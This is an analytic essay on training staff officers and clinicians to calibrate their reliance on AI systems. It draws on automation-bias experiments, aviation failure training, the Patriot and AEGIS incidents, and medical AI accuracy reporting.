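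Sorting tasks by subject doesn't work well either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied widely between prediction tasks drawn from the same data, and concluded that users must validate a model on each task separately. By this standard, "logistics", which the Department of War says its tools support, is far too broad to be an intended use. Even a single task may be too broad, since *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in the wording, length or formatting of a request can make a model fail where it would otherwise succeed.

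Models' abilities have stayed uneven through several generations, although developers fix particular weaknesses and some of the failures found in 2025 have probably gone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review published in July 2026, concluded that AI had overtaken human experts on many tasks that are well defined and easy to grade. Much staff work is neither, and the review found that people were still more reliable over long tasks and better at judging how far to trust their own answers.

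### The consultants who had training

The best-known experiment on this problem included a group that received training, and that group did worst. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran it in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and the peer-reviewed version appeared in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, so the findings about the model are out of date, though those about people may have held up better.

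The researchers gave 385 consultants 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all about inventing and launching a new shoe. The other 373 had to advise a fictional company on which of its three brands to invest in. The company's spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in interviews with its staff. The researchers revised this problem until GPT-4 got it wrong when someone simply pasted in the material. Within each group, they randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training.

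The training lasted about 30 minutes, according to *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023). It covered good practice, included a worked example and let the consultants try GPT-4 on a task they had just finished. Those who were about to work on the brand problem also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such problems.

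On the shoe tasks the training seemed to help. Graders gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to people without AI, 5.7 to those with GPT-4 and 5.9 to those who also had the training. The brand problem went the other way:

| Group | People | Correct recommendation | Average time | Graders' score for the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 out of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 out of 10 |
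| GPT-4 and training | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 out of 10 |

Both groups that used GPT-4 did clearly worse than the group without it, so the damage from GPT-4 itself is well established. The further drop in the trained group is less certain. If the training had made no difference, a gap that large would still turn up by chance in nearly one experiment in ten. A rough calculation from the table puts the effect of the training between a loss of 22 percentage points and a gain of one, so the training may have done no harm but is unlikely to have helped much.

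Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, but add that the result doesn't mean all training fails. The times in the table are consistent with this suspicion, since the trained group spent the least time on the problem. The training may have led people to rely on GPT-4 more, which would explain the results on both kinds of task. Relying on it more would help when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong, which is the opposite of calibrated reliance. But different people did the two kinds of task, so the experiment can't show this happening in any one person.

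Course designers can learn most from the warning. The trainers told people that GPT-4 was weak at problem solving before giving them a problem to solve. But "problem solving" covers much of a consultant's work, including parts that GPT-4 did well, so the warning was hard to apply. A pilot would have similar trouble applying "be careful in strong winds", but could follow a specific limit such as "no automatic landing above 20 knots of crosswind". The trainers also spent much of the half-hour teaching people how to get more out of the tool, which may have made the warning less noticeable.

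The better marks for argument make the result more worrying for staff work. The graders didn't know the correct recommendation and rated work done with GPT-4 as clearer and more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong, and a commander reading a staff paper often doesn't know the correct recommendation either.

The experiment's main limitation is that it included only one problem beyond the model's ability, which the researchers had designed for that purpose. It can't show how often consultants would meet such problems in ordinary work, or whether they would do better with practice on several.

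### Guessing from one answer

Without a stated limit, people form their own idea of what a model can do, usually by trying it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this by asking online volunteers how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them how a model had answered a different question, and asking whether they wanted to change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The changes they did make followed consistent patterns, and people were more likely to change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

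These patterns can make a more capable model worse in practice. The paper describes two hypothetical models that both get all arithmetic right. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. A user of the weaker model soon learns to give it only arithmetic and gets no errors. A user of the stronger one sees it handle multivariable calculus and concludes that it can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

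To find out whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each expectation as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's belief that it would be right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. If someone is 90% sure of an answer, the score is 0.9 when it is right but only 0.1α when it is wrong. A larger α represents work in which mistakes cost more. With α at 1, it makes sense to use the model whenever success seems more likely than not. With α at 99, the user should be at least 99% sure.

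GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty, with 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the penalty was largest, it scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored best, at 0.392. The authors conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But the scores under the largest penalty differ very little, and the beliefs in this comparison came from a statistical model fitted to the survey. The volunteers also based each judgement on a single answer, while an officer who uses a model every day sees many more.

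More experience may not correct the habit. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict which choices GPT-4o would make for a user. On average, their predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what the model chose.

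None of this newer work repeats the survey by Vafa and colleagues with the models of 2026, so nobody knows whether the false confidence has grown or shrunk. It can still arise because people tend to judge a model as they would a person, and the models' abilities are uneven. Today's models also get more right overall, so users have more successes to generalise from and see fewer errors that might change their minds.

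An officer who wants a model to count the vehicles in forty patrol reports would learn more by testing it on several sets of old reports for which she already knows the count than by asking it a hard question about enemy doctrine. If it answers the doctrine question very well, she may well trust it to count vehicles without having tested whether it can.

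## Training on known failures and on surprises

A system can fail even on a task that suits it, so trainees also have to learn what its failures look like. In aviation, they learn this largely from a failure catalogue.

### How engineers build a catalogue

Engineers usually use two methods to identify what could go wrong. In a hazard analysis, they start with something the system must do, such as show the crew how fast they are flying, and work out what would happen if it stopped doing so or did it wrongly. This can reveal dangers that arise when no part has broken. In failure modes and effects analysis, which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure, they list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects up to the whole system. They can then find faults that nobody had thought to worry about.

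Many manufacturers and hospitals then rank the entries. In a common version, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. A drug pump fault that scores 9, 2 and 8 gets 144 and ranks above a more frequent fault that scores 5, 7 and 3 and gets 105. The arithmetic is crude, because a failure that scores 8 for difficulty of detection isn't necessarily twice as hard to detect as one that scores 4. But it does make teams rank a failure higher if people are unlikely to notice it.

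Pilots use checklists and simulator sessions to prepare for failures they can act on. For example, an airliner measures its speed through small tubes that face into the airflow. If ice blocks them, the speed displays may disagree and the autopilot may disconnect. On a Boeing 737 with its flaps up, the pilots switch off the autopilot and automatic throttle, hold the nose 4 degrees above the horizon and set the engines to about 75% fan speed. This keeps the aircraft flying safely while they work out which display to believe. An instructor can simulate the blockage at any time, watch how the trainees respond and repeat the exercise.

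### Lists of language-model errors

Researchers have made lists of language-model errors too. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* separates false facts, statements that conflict with the context, statements that conflict with the material the user supplied, and invented citations. These are all forms of fabrication, but other lists add agreement with whatever the user seems to believe, sensitivity to small changes in wording, and omission. An officer who reads such a list learns what can go wrong, but seldom when to expect it. Comparing an entry for an aircraft with one for a model that summarises patrol reports makes the difference clear.

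| | Blocked speed sensor on a 737 | Report missing from a model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Ice or another obstruction in the tubes | Usually unknown for the model in use, though long source material may make it more likely |
| Sign | Speed displays disagree, or the speed doesn't fit the aircraft's angle and power | None in the summary |
| Response | Automation off, known angle and power, then the checklist | Compare the summary with all the reports |
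| Practice | The simulator reproduces the failure on demand | The instructor deletes a report from a sound summary, or finds a real omission |

The entry for the model lists a response but no sign to tell the officer when to use it. Pilots follow the procedure for a blocked tube only when the displays look wrong, which may never happen in a whole career. The officer would have to compare the summary with the reports every time. Fabrication also lacks a sign because, as *The Verification Gap* notes, it reads as fluently as accurate text.

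Some of the conditions under which models fail are known. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that models shift towards an opinion the user has stated, and often abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. An officer can avoid the shift towards her own opinion by not telling the model which plan she prefers. Liu and colleagues found, also in 2023, that models were more likely to miss a fact in the middle of a long text than one near the beginning or end. Newer models do much better on simple tests of this, so an instructor who still taught the finding as a rule might have officers checking the wrong pages. Entries about models can therefore include conditions, but somebody has to keep testing whether they still hold.

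A bare list of errors can help with that testing. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* doubts that sorting failures into types directly shows how to prevent them, but says it can help find hazards during tests. A headquarters could take "omission" from the list, run its model on old sets of reports, and check whether omissions are more common when the reports are long, repetitive or contradictory.

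### Does practice on one failure help with another?

No list of model errors will be complete, so it matters whether practising on some failures makes people better at catching others. In several experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology, volunteers supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The volunteers could check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could record exactly what people had checked.

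In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. They warned every student that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students. For the rest, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they found out. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes and dealt with 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

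When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with an aid that missed faults had taught students to watch the system when no alarm sounded, but it hadn't made them check what the aid told them.

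By the next missed fault, the students without failures in training had met one in the test, and their error rate had fallen to 22%, close to the other group's 18%. They seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from the training, so the main advantage of the training was that students learned this before they met a real failure. These percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people.

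By contrast, in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But they didn't monitor the system any more closely when the aid was silent.

Another experiment used a similar simulation with 45 people and a week's gap between training and testing. One group trained with a fully reliable aid, one with an aid that missed faults and one with an aid that misdiagnosed them. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with the aid that missed faults later met a wrong diagnosis. A possible reason is that every diagnosis this aid gave in training was right, so people may have learned to trust its diagnoses and to worry when it gave none.

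Practice on the same kind of failure seems to help. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students with a diagnostic aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and the other half only correct ones. It then gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones in a row. This final error misled nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail (20%), but only two of the 44 who had (about 5%). The number of correct diagnoses before it made no significant difference, so the effect of one early failure did not quickly wear off.

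Of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six hadn't checked everything they needed to. The other five had opened every relevant reading, but four of them seemed to have taken in little of what they looked at. An instructor who recorded only whether trainees opened the readings would have passed all five.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since some people made errors after every kind of training. But a fall from 20% to 5% is still useful. The results count against relying on a general warning, since everyone in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues had one and 74% followed the wrong diagnosis. Warnings about language models may work no better. In a randomised trial reported in *'ChatGPT can make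 mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), telling medical students that ChatGPT can err had no meaningful effect on their diagnoses.

These experiments suggest that staff officers who have practised only on invented references may not get better at noticing missing reports. The comparison is inexact because the Berlin aid had an alarm and a diagnosis, which users could easily think of as separate functions, whereas a language model produces one piece of text. Its users may be more likely to judge it as a whole, as the pilots in the experiment by Arnold and colleagues seem to have done when they stopped consulting their adviser. Practice on one kind of error might then make officers suspicious of everything, so that they would catch more errors but also reject more sound work.

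### Training for surprises

Defenders of the old methods could reply that aviation no longer depends on the catalogue of known failures alone. For decades, airline pilots returned to the simulator at fixed intervals to repeat much the same emergencies, especially an engine failure at take-off. In 2013 the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) published a manual for a different approach, evidence-based training. Its premise is that nobody can foresee every plausible accident and the next one may be completely unexpected. Pilots still practise set manoeuvres, but they spend more time on varied scenarios, and instructors assess general competencies such as problem solving, communication and managing workload.

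The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows why the older approach wasn't enough. Ice blocked the speed sensors at cruising altitude, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall from which it never recovered. All 228 people on board died. The sensor failure was a known one with its own procedure. The French investigators found that the two co-pilots at the controls had practised the procedure, but never at high altitude, where an aircraft handles differently.

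Evidence-based training also groups failures in a way that may suit language models. ICAO's manual sorts malfunctions by what they require of the crew. Some need immediate action, some make the aircraft hard to control, some disable instruments, and others have consequences the crew must manage for the rest of the flight. Crews can then practise one malfunction from each group instead of every malfunction. This fits the Berlin results, in which practice helped only with failures that required the same kind of checking.

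An instructor could group a model's errors by what an officer must do to find them. She can find a total that doesn't add up just by reading the draft carefully. Finding a misquotation or an invented reference requires opening the source the draft cites. An omission is harder to find because she has to look at material that isn't in the draft. Checking can't reveal whether a forecast is wrong, although she can examine the evidence behind it. These groups depend on the officer's task rather than on the model, so they would still apply after the model is updated. Practice on one error in a group may help her find the others, but that is a guess an experiment could test.

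The best direct evidence for training on surprises comes from *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018). Twenty pilots flew a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them and practised handling failures that made it difficult to control. Ten practised in an unpredictable and varied way, and the other ten practised the same failures in a predictable way. All of them then faced a surprise that they could handle by applying what they had learned. The group with unpredictable practice had been slower to identify failures during training, but it understood and handled the surprise better. The groups did equally well on two other tests, so it is unlikely that one simply had better pilots. With ten people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

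*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* shows that people learn more from a catalogue of known failures if they can't guess which one comes next. Both groups practised the same failures, so the experiment doesn't show that surprise can replace the catalogue. The finding is useful for staff training, because people taking a class called "Spotting invented references" know what to look for before it starts. An instructor could instead mix drafts containing several kinds of error with sound ones, without saying which is which.

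Surprise training has a more serious limit when applied to language models, because it prepares people for problems they have already noticed. In a surprise scenario, the aircraft rolls or an alarm sounds, and the pilot has to work out what is wrong under stress. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2019) taught twelve pilots a general method for this, called COOL (calm down, observe, outline, lead), and then tested them in four startling scenarios. The method requires no facts about a particular machine, so a staff officer could learn it too. But a draft that leaves out the fuel trucks gives no warning like a roll or an alarm, and an officer who doesn't notice the omission has no reason to use the method.

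In *Training Challenges in Human–AI teaming*, Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) propose extending evidence-based training to AI in the cockpit. They argue that earlier automation was stable enough for pilots to "rehearse failure modes", and that pilots now need practice in recognising when they are confused about what a system is doing and why. In some of their proposed scenarios, the AI would behave ambiguously and no response would be clearly right or wrong. Such sessions might teach crews to voice doubts, but instructors couldn't tell whether the doubts were justified, so the sessions couldn't show that anyone's reliance was better calibrated. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no trial of it.

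### Patriot and AEGIS

A narrow system can still surprise its users if nobody teaches them how it fails. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, which draws on the Army psychologist John Hawley, traces the problem partly to the history of Patriot's software. Much of that software came from Safeguard, a Cold War system for stopping nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere. Safeguard's software favoured shooting because almost anything it detected there would have been hostile, and letting one missile through could have killed millions of people. Patriot operated lower down, among friendly aircraft, but its software kept the bias towards shooting.

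The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot's computer had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, because the criteria for recognising such missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world. The crew had trained on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

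It is less clear who knew about these weaknesses before the war. The criteria were part of the design, so engineers could have written a catalogue entry warning that a friendly aircraft might match them. But according to Breaking Defense, neither Army leaders nor Patriot crews understood the software's bias towards firing. The design alone doesn't prove that anyone had recognised the danger and failed to pass it on.

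The loss of the F-18 is a clearer failure of teaching. After the Tornado was shot down, the Army put Patriot launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode so it could keep tracking threats. When a sensor glitch falsely reported an incoming missile, an officer ordered the crews to bring their launchers to "ready". He meant that they should prepare to fire, but following the order reconnected the launchers to the computer, which was still in automatic mode, and a missile launched. A line in a checklist could have warned crews that switching to "ready" in automatic mode could launch a missile.

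Kahn and colleagues also blame how the Army taught people to use Patriot. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics found that its training favoured rote drills over judgement. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a soldier confirmed the computer's mistake. Catalogue training in general carries this risk, because people who drill a response until it is automatic may stop asking whether the situation calls for it.

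The Navy's AEGIS system does much the same job, but the Navy gives more of the decisions to people. Several sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warns that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by radio may be malfunctioning, so a missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile. The manual tells crews to get as many air units as possible to look at the aircraft. If there is no time for that, it tells them to assume the aircraft is an enemy, which is dangerous in crowded airspace.

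In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing 290 people. AEGIS had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Their error was to disregard correct output, so more suspicion of the machine wouldn't have helped. The manual came out three years after the shootdown, so the case can't test its advice. A few incidents in different wars also can't establish that the Navy's approach is safer than the Army's.

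Organizations that use language models could easily make the same mistake of finding a failure and not teaching users about it. If a headquarters tests its model and finds that it leaves reports out of long summaries, but only files the result with the procurement papers, its officers will be no better prepared than the Patriot crews.

### Planting errors in a draft

An instructor who has no catalogue of known failures can still give trainees failures to practise on. She can take a model's summary of old patrol reports, check it thoroughly and then introduce one error, such as raising a count from six vehicles to twelve or deleting the fuel trucks. Because she knows where each error is, she can mix altered summaries with sound ones and measure how many errors the trainees catch and how often they reject good work.

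The instructor's answer key covers only what she has changed or checked. If she missed an error, a trainee who finds it will appear to be wrong, so someone should review unexpected objections before marking them as mistakes. Planting errors also works badly for judgements about enemy intentions. An instructor can insert a conclusion that contradicts the reports, but she can't write an answer key for a question on which competent officers would disagree.

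A harder problem is that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. An instructor tends to plant errors she has already thought of, and her edits may leave traces, such as a total that no longer matches the paragraph below it. Trainees might learn to spot these traces, which a model's own errors often lack because the model generates later sentences that follow from the mistake.

One solution is for the instructor to collect real errors by running the model on old material with known answers and keeping the drafts in which it went wrong. In a course described in *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, medical students had AI write clinical cases and presented them to teachers, who corrected the errors and explained their reasoning. Students said that without this review they might have learned false information. The errors were real, but an expert had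 to check every case to find them. A staff college could reduce this work by having experts check a set of drafts once and using the set with many classes, until its errors were no longer typical of the newest model.

The number of errors also matters. Experimenters often plant many, because studying rare errors takes long, expensive sessions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of radiologists in which the supposed AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 scans, and warns against applying the results directly to practice. People search differently when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

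Suppose an officer catches 80% of faulty drafts and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones. In a class where 30 of 100 drafts are faulty, she raises 31 objections and is right about 24 of them. If only 30 of 1,000 drafts at work are faulty, she will still catch 24, but she will also object to 97 sound ones. Four out of five of her objections will then be wrong, and she may stop raising them. A course could prepare her for this by starting with many errors, so that she learns what they look like, and then making them rarer.

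Airports keep up such practice on the job with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards that the image was false. A headquarters could insert errors into model drafts in the same way, but it would have to make sure that no altered draft reached a commander, which is not a risk when training uses old material.

Medical schools have begun to build exercises around language models. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much the chatbot had influenced them. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse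 gave higher influence ratings than those whose accuracy stayed the same, so the ratings didn't show whether the chatbot had helped or hurt.

The weakest students gained most, but they also had the most room to improve. Hayden and colleagues do not describe planting any errors, and a single case can't show whether a student would accept good advice and reject bad advice across many cases. The exercise also had no group that skipped the lecture and no later test. The lesson format is promising, with a known answer and a discussion led by teachers, but the exercise doesn't show that the lesson works.

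Other researchers have planted errors to test people rather than teach them, including in trials with physicians. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which Teng and colleagues exposed 111 medical students to plausible-sounding errors to see how susceptible they were. Results after training are not encouraging so far. According to *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, Waldock and colleagues found that students trained to evaluate model output identified its errors with only 56% accuracy. If the students had to judge each answer right or wrong, and half the answers were wrong, 56% would be little better than guessing.

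A military version would need little new equipment, since exercise controllers already feed staffs false and contradictory reports on a schedule. Controllers could add both sound and faulty drafts from a language model. To test whether training also helps officers catch kinds of failure they haven't practised on, they could train one group on miscounts and invented references, leave another untrained, and then give both groups drafts that omit reports. If training raised the share of officers who noticed a missing report from 40% to 60%, about 100 officers in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

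## Knowing how often a system is right

An officer who knows what a model's errors look like still has to decide how carefully to check a draft, which depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Instructors can base a precise lesson on a performance figure, but only for work that resembles the cases used to calculate it.

### What a positive result is worth

For software that answers yes or no, such as a program that looks for cancer on mammograms, testers usually report two rates. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose scans the software flags. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose scans it leaves alone. A radiologist looking at a flagged scan needs another number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged women who really have cancer. It depends on the prevalence, meaning the share of all the scanned women who have cancer:

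positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the software reads the scans of 1,000 women.

| | 1% have cancer | 20% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 10 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 9 | 180 |
| Women without cancer | 990 | 800 |
| Flagged wrongly | 99 | 80 |
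| Share of flags that are right | 9 of 108, about 8% | 180 of 260, about 69% |
| Cancers among unflagged women | 1 of 892, about 0.1% | 20 of 740, about 2.7% |

The software is the same in both columns, but a radiologist should treat its flags very differently in each. Even 1% is high for routine screening. In a Swedish trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, radiologists found cancer in five or six women per 1,000.

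Trainees can do the same calculation in their heads with odds. Dividing the sensitivity by the false alarm rate (90% by 10%) gives 9, so a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 9. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%, and odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, about 69%. A radiologist can start from what she knows about the patient, because the same flag means a higher probability of cancer in a woman whose risk was already high. The shortcut assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same across groups of patients, but they often differ because advanced disease is easier to see.

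Whether she should act on a flag also depends on the harm of each mistake. If C is the harm of acting on a false flag and M is the harm of ignoring a true one, she should act when the chance that the flag is right exceeds C / (C + M). If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for more tests, the threshold is 5%. A flag with an 8% chance of being right is therefore a good reason for a recall but not for surgery, which has a much higher threshold because it does a healthy woman far more harm.

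Clinicians are unlikely to work out these rates from experience. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later check on 38,455 hospital stays found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Those figures imply that about 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so an alert raised the probability of sepsis only from about 7% to 12%. Staff saw the alerts one patient at a time, and they saw none for the two thirds of sepsis cases that the model missed.

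### What the public record contains

An instructor can't look up the accuracy of most FDA-cleared AI devices, because the public record doesn't contain it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the agency's summaries for all 691 AI devices cleared through July 2023. Only 24% of the summaries gave the sensitivity, 22% the specificity and 6% the positive predictive value. Fewer than half stated how many cases the maker had used, and among those that did, the median was 300.

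Later audits found little improvement. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that complete sensitivity and specificity were disclosed for fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered 903 devices approved through August 2024, and RAPS (2025) reported that these measures were typically unavailable for them too.

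Evidence that a device helps patients is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found that only three of the devices cleared through early December 2025 had been tested on patient outcomes. HealthDay (2026) reported that only 2.5% of the devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, in which researchers set out the plan before collecting the data.

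These counts make the gap look somewhat wider than it is. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that about one in four entries on the FDA's list concerns an imaging system rather than standalone software. A scanner that uses AI to sharpen a picture may give no yes-or-no answer and so have no sensitivity to report. Hospitals can also get information that the public summaries leave out. For programs that help radiologists find abnormalities, federal rules require the labelling to include a detailed summary of the performance tests. But fewer than a quarter of the public summaries give even the sensitivity, so a published figure can't have been a general condition for using AI in medicine. Many clinicians must have learned to work with these devices without a published figure, though they may not have learned to rely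 on them correctly.

A published figure can also mislead if the test cases differ from the patients. At a prevalence of 1%, a maker would need 10,000 ordinary scans to get 100 cancers, so it might instead assemble a test set in which half the scans show cancer. Software with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a positive predictive value of 90% on that set but 8% in screening. An instructor who taught radiologists the 90% figure would be teaching them to accept about a hundred false flags for every nine true ones.

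The mix of cases may affect the radiologist as well. Some clinics use AI to sort scans into groups by how likely they are to show cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a reader who gets a group with many cancers may unknowingly change her threshold for recalling a patient.

### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

People who aren't told how often a system is right can try to estimate it from the system's record. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what a patient needs next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

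| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, yet its members still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggested category was too high, making a scan look more suspicious than it was, the inexperienced readers followed it furthest. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced.

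All three groups of radiologists also chose a wrong category on nearly a fifth of the scans with a correct suggestion, so they weren't simply accepting everything. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist got about 25 of the last 40 scans right. The pretend system got 28 right, so she would have scored higher by copying it. Just being more suspicious wouldn't have helped her much, because she needed to know which suggestions to suspect.

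Ten correct suggestions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a system that is right 80% of the time will get ten in a row right about once in nine attempts. The experiment can't show that the flawless start caused the later mistakes, because no group saw an error early on. But that explanation would fit a result from Reichenbach and colleagues in Berlin, where one wrong diagnosis at the start of a session made people much less likely to accept a wrong one at the end.

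Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read the scans without AI. Some of the 12 scans may have been hard for anyone, so bad advice may not account for the whole gap between the last two columns. The AI's 30% error rate is also far above that of systems in clinical use. Although the experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level are susceptible to bad advice, it can't reliably show how often this happens in a clinic.

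Two smaller experiments did include unaided reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. This result is more encouraging about experience than the mammography one, but 30 readings from a handful of people are too few to establish whether experience helps.

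In the other experiment, which concerned omission errors, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that their median sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The readers had apparently treated the lack of a prompt as evidence that a scan was clear. That is often reasonable, as the bottom row of the calculation for 1,000 women shows, but it can lead readers to miss the same cancers as the software.

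Thomas Dratsch, the mammography study's lead author, thinks systems should show their confidence, for example by displaying a probability with each output. He also recommends teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But numbers can also mislead people. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw numerical estimates of a patient's risk, some of them wrong. Even when residents had classified the scan correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. An instructor who tested only how residents classified scans would have missed this.

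### Why steady accuracy can make people worse at catching errors

A system that is nearly always right gives its users little practice at finding mistakes and little reason to look for them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people consistently made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

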